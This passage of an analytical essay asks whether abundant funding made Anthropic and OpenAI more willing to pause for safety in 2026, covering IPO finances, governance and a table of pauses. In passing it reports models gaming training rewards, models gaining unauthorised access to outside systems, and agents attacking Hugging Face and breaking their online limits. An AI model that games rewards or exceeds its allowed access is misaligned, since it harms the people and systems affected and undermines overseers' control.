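Dario Amodei and several other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and they soon had the same problem. In April 2023, TechCrunch reported that Anthropic was seeking up to $5bn over two years and planned to spend $1bn within 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the best then available. Anthropic told investors that companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

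Anyone who believes this has a strong reason to hurry, because a company that delays by a few months could lose its place at the frontier for good. In Gan's model, this belief corresponds to a very high κ, the advantage of a head start. The pitch also gave investors a reason to object to any later delay, since they had paid for a place among the leaders.

The prediction doesn't look right so far, at least for the leaders. According to thezvi, Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals' in the third quarter of 2026, but the company then regained the lead with Claude Opus 5.5. If a company can regain the lead within a few months, losing it is less of a disaster than the pitch implied.

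Amazon agreed to invest up to $4bn in Anthropic in September 2023 and became its main cloud provider. Google agreed to invest up to $2bn the following month. By 2026, Anthropic had promised to spend at least $110bn with Amazon and $111.1bn with Google, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. Anthropic acknowledged in its draft prospectus that the interests of large partners who also build rival models might not fully match its own.

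### Were these reckless gambles?

Neither case looks much like gambling for resurrection. Microsoft's investment was a good bet by any reasonable estimate, and Anthropic's pitch was typical of what founders tell investors. Neither laboratory seems to have released a dangerous model because it was about to run out of cash.

OpenAI even held a model back while it was seeking capital. In February 2019, a month before it announced the capped-profit company, it decided not to release the full GPT-2 language model because it worried about misuse. But OpenAI had no paying customers to lose at the time, and it released the full model that November.

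I think ordinary fundraising describes both episodes better, but it still changed what the laboratories had to do next. OpenAI took on a partner that wanted products, and Anthropic took on investors who had been told that the leaders of 2025 would be too far ahead to catch. This fits the critics' view that money brings its own pressure, but it also fits the opposing view that a laboratory with more money in 2019 would have got better terms.

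The terms seem to have improved for AI labs as investors became more eager to invest. In 2019, Microsoft invested $1bn in OpenAI and got a central role in selling its technology. In 2026, seven technology companies paid $26bn for Anthropic shares that generally carry no votes.

### What Anthropic raised in November 2026

News reports put the size of Anthropic's listing between $79bn and $120bn because they count different things. The breakdown below combines figures from Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) with final prospectus figures cited in Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026).

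| Amount | What it counts |
| --- | --- |
| $79.4bn | New shares that Anthropic sold to the public |
| $81.3bn | The same, plus about $2bn of shares that the co-founders sold |
| $107.3bn | The same, plus the $26bn private sale to seven technology companies |
| Nearly $120bn | The same, plus extra shares that the banks running the sale had an option to buy |
| About $117bn | What Anthropic keeps of the last total, after fees and without the founders' $2bn |

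Google and AMD had already promised some of this money. Google had agreed to provide financing under certain conditions, and its $10bn purchase reduces by the same amount what Anthropic can ask for later. AMD's $2.5bn purchase also counts towards an earlier promise. So only $13.5bn of the $26bn private sale was new financing, although Anthropic no longer has to meet any conditions to get the other $12.5bn.

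Anthropic's reported losses make it look much poorer than it is. It lost $104bn in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). But $72.4bn of the $80.7bn it lost in the first half was an accounting charge on notes that investors could convert into shares, as The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026) explains. When Anthropic's value rose, those notes became more valuable, and the company had to record the increase as a loss even though it paid out no cash. Its operating loss for the six months was only $693m.

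Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.7bn in the first quarter to $11.6bn in the second, when it made its first operating profit, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). Revenue reached about $17bn in the third quarter. According to thezvi, Anthropic took in $3.9bn more cash than it spent in the first half, so the usual runway formula didn't apply. The danger comes from payments it has agreed to make later.

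### How long the money would last

Anthropic had about $200bn in the bank after its listing, according to a WIRED article that Head Topics republished as *Anthropic’s Record-Breaking IPO Highlights the AI Giant’s Worst Enemy*. The true figure may be higher, since the $131.7bn Anthropic held at the end of June plus the $117bn from the listing comes to almost $249bn. But the company has had bills to pay since June, including taxes on its employees' shares, so $200bn is a sensible cautious estimate.

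It took some time for the total of its commitments to come out. Anthropic's public prospectus of 26 October, known as an S-1, left the figure blank, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) noted. An updated version a week later gave $895.4bn. The latest total is $900.9bn in purchase commitments and leases, almost all for computing power and infrastructure, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* (2026). The payments run for about 19 years, so:

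> average payment = $900bn ÷ 19 years = about $47bn a year
>
> coverage without revenue = $200bn ÷ $47bn a year = about 4.2 years

The payments aren't spread evenly, though. Anthropic owes $70.7bn in the 12 months after September 2026. If it paid that first and spread the rest evenly over 18 years, its cash would last 3.8 years. But Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals would cost an average of $103bn a year once suppliers have delivered everything. If payments rose to that level after the first year, $200bn would last only about 2.3 years. None of these figures includes salaries.

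Anthropic is very unlikely to lose all its revenue, so it is more useful to ask what would happen if revenue stopped growing or fell by half. Its sales were running at $81bn a year at the end of October, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic raises $81.31 billion in record IPO, largest stock-market debut ever*. Tom's Hardware's estimates imply that marketing and fees to sales partners took about 19% of revenue in the first half of the year. At that rate, Anthropic would have about 81 cents of each dollar left for computing power.

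| Yearly revenue | If payments are $70.7bn a year | If payments are $103bn a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $81bn | $5bn short, so $200bn lasts for decades | $37bn short, so it lasts 5.3 years |
| $40.5bn | $38bn short, so it lasts 5.3 years | $70bn short, so it lasts 2.8 years |

These figures still leave out salaries and any computing power Anthropic buys beyond what it has already committed to. Even so, they suggest that Anthropic could easily survive one delayed model. It would be in trouble if its growth stopped for several years after the new data centres opened.

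Understanding AI points out that Anthropic needs yearly revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars to recover what it has promised to spend. In effect, it has bet about $900bn on its own growth forecast. Its managers don't have to fear bankruptcy this year, but they must worry about anything that might slow growth for long, such as a rival with a better model. The money has therefore replaced some of the pressure to survive with pressure to compete.

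### Why slowing down wouldn't save much

If Anthropic delayed a product, it could cut very little of its spending while it waited. In the draft prospectus that CNA describes, it expected to spend at least $518bn with six partners, and about 80% of that was either impossible to cancel or due whether or not it used the computing power. If it spends less with Google than it promised, it has to pay Google the difference. The main exception was a set of deals with xAI worth up to $84.5bn, most of which Anthropic could cancel with 90 days' notice.

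In *Anthropic IPO won't be slowed by safety uproar*, Primack (2026) mentions a cynical theory that slowing AI would improve Anthropic's finances by reducing its spending on computing power. The contracts make short-run savings hard to believe, though slower growth could let Anthropic sign fewer new contracts.

Fixed payments have one advantage for safety. If Anthropic stopped training a model for three months, it would already have paid for the chips, so it could give them to its safety researchers at no extra cost. A laboratory that rented chips by the hour would be more tempted to switch them off. But Anthropic's safety researchers would still have to compete for its chips with the teams that serve customers.

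Some of the financing also gets more expensive if Anthropic grows too slowly. Under a March 2026 deal, it can borrow up to $42bn from Broadcom to help pay for leasing the chips Broadcom supplies. The interest rate rises from 9% to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*. On the full $42bn, that would cost an extra $1.7bn a year. Broadcom could also convert the debt into shares at 85% of the market price, so it would get about $49bn of shares for $42bn of debt, at other shareholders' expense.

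Broadcom has a large financial stake in Anthropic's growth. It supplies Anthropic, lends to it, guarantees some of its leases and owns $1bn of its shares. In October, banks and the investment company Blackstone agreed to provide $63bn to a new company that will buy Broadcom's chips and lease them to Anthropic (Khaleej Times, *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*, 2026). If Anthropic can't pay, Broadcom may have to cover up to about $43bn of the lenders' losses, according to UA.News.

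Zinner points out that none of this proves a supplier has used its rights to pressure Anthropic. Suppliers may not need to, because Anthropic's managers already know what the contracts would cost the company if revenue fell short.

The leases and notes also make Anthropic resemble a company funded by its shareholders less, and the indebted companies that may gamble for resurrection when they are close to failure more. With $200bn in cash, it is far from that point, but a few bad years could bring it much closer than you would expect from its cash alone.

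### How OpenAI's position compares

OpenAI seems to need even more money than Anthropic, though its published figures are estimates and targets, not a total from a prospectus. CNBC reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had told investors it aimed to spend about $600bn on computing power by 2030. If that covers five years, it averages $120bn a year, well over twice the $47bn average of Anthropic's commitments. But Anthropic's figure includes only what the company has already promised to spend, and it will surely buy more.

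Analysts at HSBC estimated in November 2025 that OpenAI would need another $207bn by 2030, even with rapidly growing revenue. OpenAI announced a $122bn funding round in March 2026. If the estimate still held, OpenAI would have about $85bn left to raise, but its revenue and plans have changed since the estimate, so the gap could be much larger or smaller.

OpenAI isn't planning to list before 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion to top SpaceX’s record debut*. Until then, it has to raise money privately. If investors lose interest in 2027, OpenAI would have to scale back its plans or accept worse terms, while Anthropic could wait. The critics would add that OpenAI needs the money because it decided to spend $600bn, which it could hardly have considered when investors were less generous.

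### Who can insist on a delay?

Suppose Anthropic's safety team wants another three months to test a model, and the chief executive wants to release it now.

Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's assessment of a model's risks is good enough and whether to go ahead. Sharma (2026), an adviser on AI standards, describes one exception in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*. The board and a separate body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks.

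The board can overrule the chief executive or replace him. Its directors have some legal freedom to put safety first because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Under Delaware law, directors of such a company must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated public purpose. Anthropic has warned investors that this duty could lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. It also disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful model over security concerns.

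The law allows a delay but doesn't require one. Shareholders can sue if they think the directors have failed to balance these interests, and in a listed company a shareholder needs no more than $2m of shares to do so. Members of the public who think a model is dangerous can't sue on those grounds.

The trust is meant to ensure that some directors care about more than profit. It has places for five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. They can't dismiss the chief executive, but they elect a majority of the directors, who can. The seven co-founders control the election of the remaining directors through a special share that carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote.

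That majority is weaker than it sounds. The trust elects three of Anthropic's seven directors by itself, and the founders effectively choose another three. The trust also nominates the seventh, but according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, it can't appoint or remove that director without the consent of a board committee that the founders are expected to control. In a dispute between the trust and the founders, the seventh director could decide whether the model goes on sale.

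The founders could also try to get rid of the trust. They would all have to agree and win a majority vote from shareholders with voting rights. Roberto Tallarita, who teaches law at Harvard, told NPR that founders and employees could join forces in this way to "neutralize" the trust during a fight over a safety delay. The threat alone might make trustees reluctant to start such a fight.

Outside shareholders can't easily defend the trust either. Sharma explains that an investor or group must hold at least 10% of certain voting shares for at least a year to enforce its terms in court. Amazon and Google together own about 28% of Anthropic, but their shares have no general vote. If most of the remaining shares have one, a 10% stake would cost up to about $80bn at the listing price. Sharma notes that the trustees, the company and the founders can enforce the agreement separately, but they may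 be on opposite sides of a dispute over safety.

OpenAI's experience in 2023 is another reason to doubt that formal powers are enough. The board of its non-profit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive that November, saying he hadn't been consistently candid. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within five days, even though the board had the legal right to remove him. The board hadn't explained its decision well, and many employees were about to sell shares at a high price, so it is hard to know whether a clearer case about safety would have gone differently.

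Defenders of Anthropic's arrangements can point out that shareholders can't force a release. Public investors can't elect any of the directors on their own, and the trustees don't lose money if the share price falls. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* describes the structure as insulating the company from investors so that it can pursue what it thinks is best for humanity. The structure gives the founders a lot of room to be careful, as long as they want to be.

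Primack also reports an argument that listing improves safety because public companies have to disclose more. The argument has some merit. Much of what outsiders know about Anthropic's finances, its contracts and the limits of the trust comes from documents it had to publish to list, and OpenAI has published much less.

The critics' best reply is that the founders' wishes could change. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, said in comments carried by Head Topics that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. thezvi thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, so its members may not see the danger in a model that the company's own engineers consider ready. For now, the structure mostly keeps investors from overriding the founders, and it gives the public less protection if the founders judge badly.

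### What a 90-day delay would cost

Sharma suggests a way for a board to find out whether the company would keep its safety promises under commercial pressure. Before approving a model's launch, the board would ask the chief financial officer to work out what a 90-day delay would do to the company. The analysis would cover which computing bills would continue, what the company would still owe its customers, and what would happen to its cash, financial forecasts and employees' pay.

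He doesn't think 90 days is the right length for every delay. The aim is to find out, while the board still has time to set money aside or change a contract, whether using a safeguard would cause a financial crisis. He also wants the board to decide in advance who can order a pause, what evidence would trigger it and who can overrule it. Anyone who overrules a pause should have to record the reasons before the release, and managers who bypass the rules should face consequences.

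Sharma doesn't work through the numbers, but a rough estimate is possible for Anthropic. Suppose a 90-day delay costs the company a quarter of its revenue for that period and lowers its share price by 10%.

| Item | Rough effect of a 90-day delay |
| --- | --- |
| Committed computing bills | $17.4bn, which Anthropic would owe anyway |
| Lost revenue | $5bn |
| Cash | Down by up to 2.5% of $200bn |
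| Broadcom debt, if fully drawn and if Anthropic misses the revenue conditions | Up to $1.7bn a year in extra interest |
| Employees' shares, which NPR estimates at $232bn | Down by about $23bn |

The quarter and the 10% are guesses, but Anthropic would pass the cash part of the test even if they were far too low. If it earned nothing for 90 days, it would lose about $20bn of revenue and still have most of its money.

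The loss to employees is more than four times the lost revenue. It averages over $4m for each of the 5,300 staff, although the shares are certainly not divided equally. Each founder would lose more than $2bn on paper. The founders and staff are the people who would have to ask for the delay, approve it or carry it out. A fall of that size would not be unusual. The shares dropped about 8% on their second day, from a first-day close of $97 to $88.91.

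Falling share prices may matter less to people who joined Anthropic because of its mission. The founders plan to give away most of their wealth, and an employee who has just become a multimillionaire can afford to lose some money. Kreps expects sudden wealth to raise the stakes inside the company, but wealth could also make some employees more willing to object, because they no longer need the job.

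The test could also backfire, because it puts an exact price on a delay but none on the harm the delay might prevent. A chief executive who wants to go ahead could use the figures to argue against waiting. A board could reduce this problem by asking the safety team to estimate the danger at the same time, even if that estimate is much less precise.

The hardest figure to estimate is how many customers would never come back. If a rival released a better model during the 90 days and Anthropic permanently lost a quarter of its customers' spending, the cost would be $20bn a year instead of a one-time $5bn. Anthropic could survive that too, but it would have to pay for the computing power it had ordered out of much less revenue than it had planned on.

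## What well-funded laboratories did when safety and speed conflicted

Anthropic and OpenAI were richer in 2026 than they had ever been, and both ran into problems serious enough to justify slowing down. If money makes laboratories more careful, the effect should have been visible that year. Both companies stopped or delayed work several times, but less than two weeks after raising $30bn, Anthropic also withdrew a promise to pause.

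### Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause

According to Semafor, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once required the company to stop training a model that reached a certain level of capability unless it could be certain that the model would be safe. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced this requirement with more flexible responses. A board member contrasted the new approach with "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

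According to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company's main reason for this change was its rivals, and Jared Kaplan defended it by saying that competitors were "blazing ahead". The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. Anthropic's condition for pausing depends on how close the nearest rival is, so it would be the same for a rich company or a poor one.

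Anthropic could easily have paid for a pause. It had closed a $30bn funding round at a $380bn valuation on 12 February, according to *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, an essay on the blog Tech Trenches. Anthropic spent about $1bn a month on computing power for training and research in the first half of 2026, so the round alone would have covered that bill for two and a half years.

According to the essay, Anthropic's reasoning was sound, which is more worrying than bad faith would have been. Nobody forced the company to change its policy, but it gave up its strongest safety commitment once that commitment became a disadvantage. The essay's title refers to what Anthropic could "afford", but the risk that mattered was falling behind, and $30bn didn't remove it.

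Anthropic's defenders can reply that it was still able to pause after giving up its promise to do so. It slowed down several times later that year, although rivals and the public could no longer count on it to do so.

### What the two laboratories stopped in 2026

The table lists the main cases, drawing on Anthropic's account in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), OpenAI's statements, and news reports.

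| When | Laboratory | What prompted it | What stopped | For how long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February | Anthropic | A model was gaming its training rewards | Anthropic discarded recent training and went back to an earlier version | 3 days of training lost |
| April | Anthropic | Faulty training tasks were outpacing the people who checked them | All changes to training tasks | About a month |
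| April to early summer | Anthropic | Growing danger of theft and attack | Most new product features, while about 150 engineers worked on security, reliability and privacy | 2–3 months |
| April to June | Anthropic | Claude Mythos was too good at finding software flaws | General release of any model of that class | About 2 months |
| July and August | Anthropic | Its models got into outside computer systems during tests | Outside cybersecurity tests and the riskier training tasks | Several weeks, longer for some tasks |
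| August | OpenAI | Its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face | Training to prepare its latest models for release | 2 weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Its agents broke limits on what they could do online | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Until OpenAI trusts its new safeguards |
| September | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra didn't reliably stay within its authorised tasks | Its planned October release | Open-ended |
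| November | Anthropic | No incident, according to Anthropic | The start of training for its next model | At least 6 weeks |

Neither company has put a dollar figure on any of these decisions.

### Anthropic's precautions in the spring

Anthropic's spring measures are useful evidence because they came before the summer's incidents, so public embarrassment can't explain them. But the account of them comes from Anthropic, which published it on 31 August, when it had good reason to stress how careful it had been.

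In February, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was finding ways to earn rewards in training without doing the tasks properly. It threw away three days of work and restarted from a version that hadn't learned to do this. In April, it froze changes to the tasks it uses for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. That month it flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use and put them back only after fixing them. The freeze didn't apply to training itself, so it may have caused little delay.

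The larger effort was on security. In August, Anthropic announced the transfer of about 150 product engineers to security work, which had begun in early April. Some researchers also left model training for security work, and each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its old job. Most had done so by early summer.

If each engineer costs $500,000 a year, three months of work by 150 of them costs about $19m, less than 0.1% of the $30bn the company had just raised. The new features they would otherwise have built were probably worth more than $19m. A laboratory that needed new features to win next month's customers would have found it much harder to spare the engineers, so the security effort is probably the best example from 2026 of slack making safety work possible.

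Anthropic's size may have helped as much as its cash. The 150 engineers it moved were less than 3% of its staff, but they would have been half the staff of a 300-person laboratory.

Holding back Mythos had a clearer commercial cost. Anthropic limited the model to around forty companies in April, according to Tech Trenches, and released a comparable model, Claude Fable 5, to the public on 9 June. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article on a partisan site, reports Amodei as saying that the decision probably lost Anthropic a large part of a lead of several months. Giving up part of a lead for caution fits the new policy, which allows for a pause when Anthropic is well ahead, better than it fits the idea that cash made the difference.

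### The pauses after the summer's incidents

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems in three incidents, and the UK's AI Security Institute reported another on 4 August. Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It also paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks while it built a system to detect and block such behaviour. Testing and most training had resumed by the end of August.

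OpenAI made a similar choice in August, pausing some training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI said it had also kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August. Six days after restarting that run, it began to release GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship.

Both companies were reportedly preparing for trillion-dollar share sales at the time. A delay can make a company less attractive to investors, so the pauses are some evidence that financial ambition didn't rule out caution. But Fortune (2026) reported that the two seemed to be competing to show which took safety more seriously. After a public failure, a short pause may help a company more than it hurts by reassuring investors, customers and politicians, so a company that wanted only to protect its share price might have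 paused too.

In September, OpenAI went further, saying it would stop all other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models until it was confident in its additional safeguards. News reports differ on the cause. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) ties the pause to an incident on 20 September, while the Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) ties it to earlier incidents over the summer.

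Days later, the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This is the closest real case to the example of a laboratory that finds a fault in a finished model. OpenAI held the model back even though it needed a lot of new capital and a rival was about to list on the stock market. It could keep selling GPT-6 Astra in the meantime, which must have made the decision easier.

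OpenAI hasn't said how large the "real competitive cost" of its pause was. The market didn't expect a long absence. When thezvi reviewed Anthropic's prospectus in late October, he thought Claude Opus 5.5 was the best model available and would remain so at least until OpenAI released GPT-6.2 versions of its models.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

In its most recent delay, Anthropic put off pre-training a new frontier model for more than a month to protect the model's weights, as it disclosed in its prospectus of 26 October. Pre-training is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from a huge body of text. The weights are the learned numbers that make the model work, and anyone who steals them can run it. Anthropic also warned investors that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns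 Ahead Of IPO*.

On 30 November, Amodei said Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January 2027, to improve the model's security and alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend). He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic continued its smaller research projects and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied in January, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

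Freedom Bunker treats the October and November announcements as describing the same delay, which is probably right, since both concern the start of pre-training and give security as a reason. If so, Anthropic had already decided on the delay when it listed on 19 November, so the money from the listing can't have been necessary for the decision. But the company knew that money was probably coming, and it already had about $131bn in June.

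Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports. A company with a three-month lead would lose half of it. METR's estimate that AI time horizons double every 89 days gives another way to measure the cost:

> 2^(42 ÷ 89) = about 1.39

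On that trend, the length of tasks the best models can handle grows by a factor of 1.39 in six weeks. If a model came out six weeks late, the longest tasks it could handle would be about 28% shorter than those its best rival could handle by then. This assumes the whole delay carries through to the release date, but Anthropic may make up some of the time.

The delay doesn't seem to have cost Anthropic much revenue yet. It released Claude Fable 5.2 and a restricted Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. In the essay, Amodei also said Anthropic was holding back new frontier releases until it got better at detecting misuse, which could cost more than the training delay.

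Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and is moving more than 100 others. In April it mainly took engineers from product work, so the new transfers are more likely to slow model development.

Even with the delay, Anthropic is moving faster than it did two years ago. According to Freedom Bunker, METR found in November that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Even if Anthropic made no progress for six weeks, it would still advance about 1.8 times as much in a year as at the earlier pace (46 ÷ 52 × 2).

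Some critics doubt that Anthropic chose to wait. One critic quoted by Freedom Bunker accused the company of missing its schedule and then presenting the delay as moral restraint. Outsiders can't rule this out because they never saw the schedule. But Anthropic gave security as the reason in a prospectus, where a false statement could get it sued, so inventing one would have been a strange risk. It may have had other reasons too.

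Google, one of its rivals, did not wait and released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google is probably under less financial pressure than Anthropic or OpenAI, so these releases are some evidence against the view that money makes laboratories slow down. However, Google may not have had comparable problems to fix.

### What Amodei thinks stops a laboratory from slowing alone

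In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and that the attack on Hugging Face suggested more capable agents with similar faults could do enormous damage.

He proposed three steps:

1. Each company would give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, so that they could check whether it was keeping its safety promises.
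2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Amodei thought the second step needed the whole industry and, for some measures, government help. His plan includes a waiver from competition law because rivals who agree to limit what they produce can break it, as The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* explains. Because laws take time, he also wanted companies to start setting voluntary standards together, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

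Amodei warned that "commercial incentives" could drive a race to the bottom, and said a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage" or America's lead. He was describing competition for money, not a shortage of it, and a company with $200bn can lose its commercial advantage as easily as one with $2bn.

Anthropic had set a similar condition in June, saying it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. It wanted "multiple well-resourced labs" in several countries to stop under the same conditions. On this account, the obstacle to slowing down is what other labs do, and making all of them richer wouldn't remove it.

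The other obstacle Amodei names is a lack of useful work to do during a slowdown. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. The six-week training delay at Anthropic, where he is chief executive, is far shorter than that.

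Amodei's proposals for AI that helps to build its successors show the same gap. Anthropic is trying out a rule that it will wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it to make the next one more capable. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days. He calls Anthropic's rule a first step, so the company may extend it. For now, though, its delay is less than a quarter of what he would accept if rivals had to wait too. The difference roughly measures how much competition, rather than money, limits what one company will do alone.

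thezvi found a related tension in Anthropic's prospectus. He read it as saying that the company would accept evaluators but that further slowing had to happen across the industry. He also took its core business plan to be AI that improves AI, without which Anthropic expected to lose to its rivals. The November delay shows that Anthropic will do a little more alone than he inferred from the prospectus. But a company whose business depends on speeding up AI research has a strong reason to keep any waiting period short.

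Competition has hindered even the first step. A rich laboratory can easily afford a few evaluators, but thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies haven't provided the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. Having twice as much money wouldn't make them less afraid of losing it to rivals.

Coordination is also difficult because companies have little reason to trust an agreement if they can't check each other's compliance. The New Indian Express points out that a data centre training a new model looks much the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

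Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doesn't accept that Amodei is describing an obstacle he can't control. Karpf agrees that competition for customers and investors' money is dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning it. A company in front could set a slower pace more easily than anyone else. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but defends it because a leader has more influence over how others behave. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he adds that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. thezvi thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing despite short-term disadvantages and sometimes doesn't.

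Abundant capital can help a single laboratory pay for a pause, but the amount already invested in AI may make an agreement harder to reach. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that roughly 40% of the stock market was tied to expectations about AI, and that a record third of American wealth was in those shares. A government that forced every laboratory to slow down could make millions of voters poorer, which can make a pause harder to impose.

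### How much the pauses tell us about money

The pauses show that rich laboratories will sometimes give up speed for safety. They say much less about whether the money was the reason.

Most of the pauses in the second half of the year followed incidents or faults that the companies had to address. Under both main views of the race, a laboratory would probably stop for a few weeks after its agents had attacked another company. Suppose the chance of a pause is 90% if money makes laboratories careful and 80% if it doesn't. Someone who thought the two views equally likely would then, after seeing a pause, raise their confidence that money makes laboratories careful only from 50% to 53%. Anthropic's spring precautions and its November delay are stronger evidence because they were voluntary and no public incident forced them.

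The pauses were also too short to test the argument properly. Extra cash matters only for delays that a poor laboratory couldn't survive, and the poor laboratory in the first example could last about ten weeks on half its revenue. The August training pauses lasted weeks, and the current delay was planned to last at least six weeks. Anthropic and OpenAI also kept selling their existing models, so they probably lost much less than half their revenue. A laboratory with only a few months of cash could have survived most of these delays, as long as investors didn't lose confidence in it.

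Every company at the frontier is rich or has a rich parent company, so we can't see whether a poor one with the same faults would have carried on. Comparing the same companies over time doesn't settle the question either. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 and Anthropic withheld the first Claude when both were far poorer, but they also had fewer customers to lose.

Comparing the dates of pauses with the dates of funding rounds doesn't help much. Anthropic closed one round on 12 February, announced another on 28 May and listed on 19 November. Every day in that period was within about three months of a large fundraising, so nearly anything the company did would look like a response to new money.

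February's policy change is harder to reconcile with the argument that abundant capital calms the race, because Anthropic explained the change by pointing to its competitors when it had plenty of cash. At most, money seems to have let companies afford short delays, while their distance from rivals affected how long they were willing to wait.

In January, Anthropic will decide whether to delay training again, which it has said it will do if its security and alignment work isn't finished. By then it will have the proceeds of the listing, shareholders who want growth, and perhaps a rival with a better model. A much longer delay under those conditions would be stronger evidence that abundant capital can calm the race than any of the pauses in 2026.
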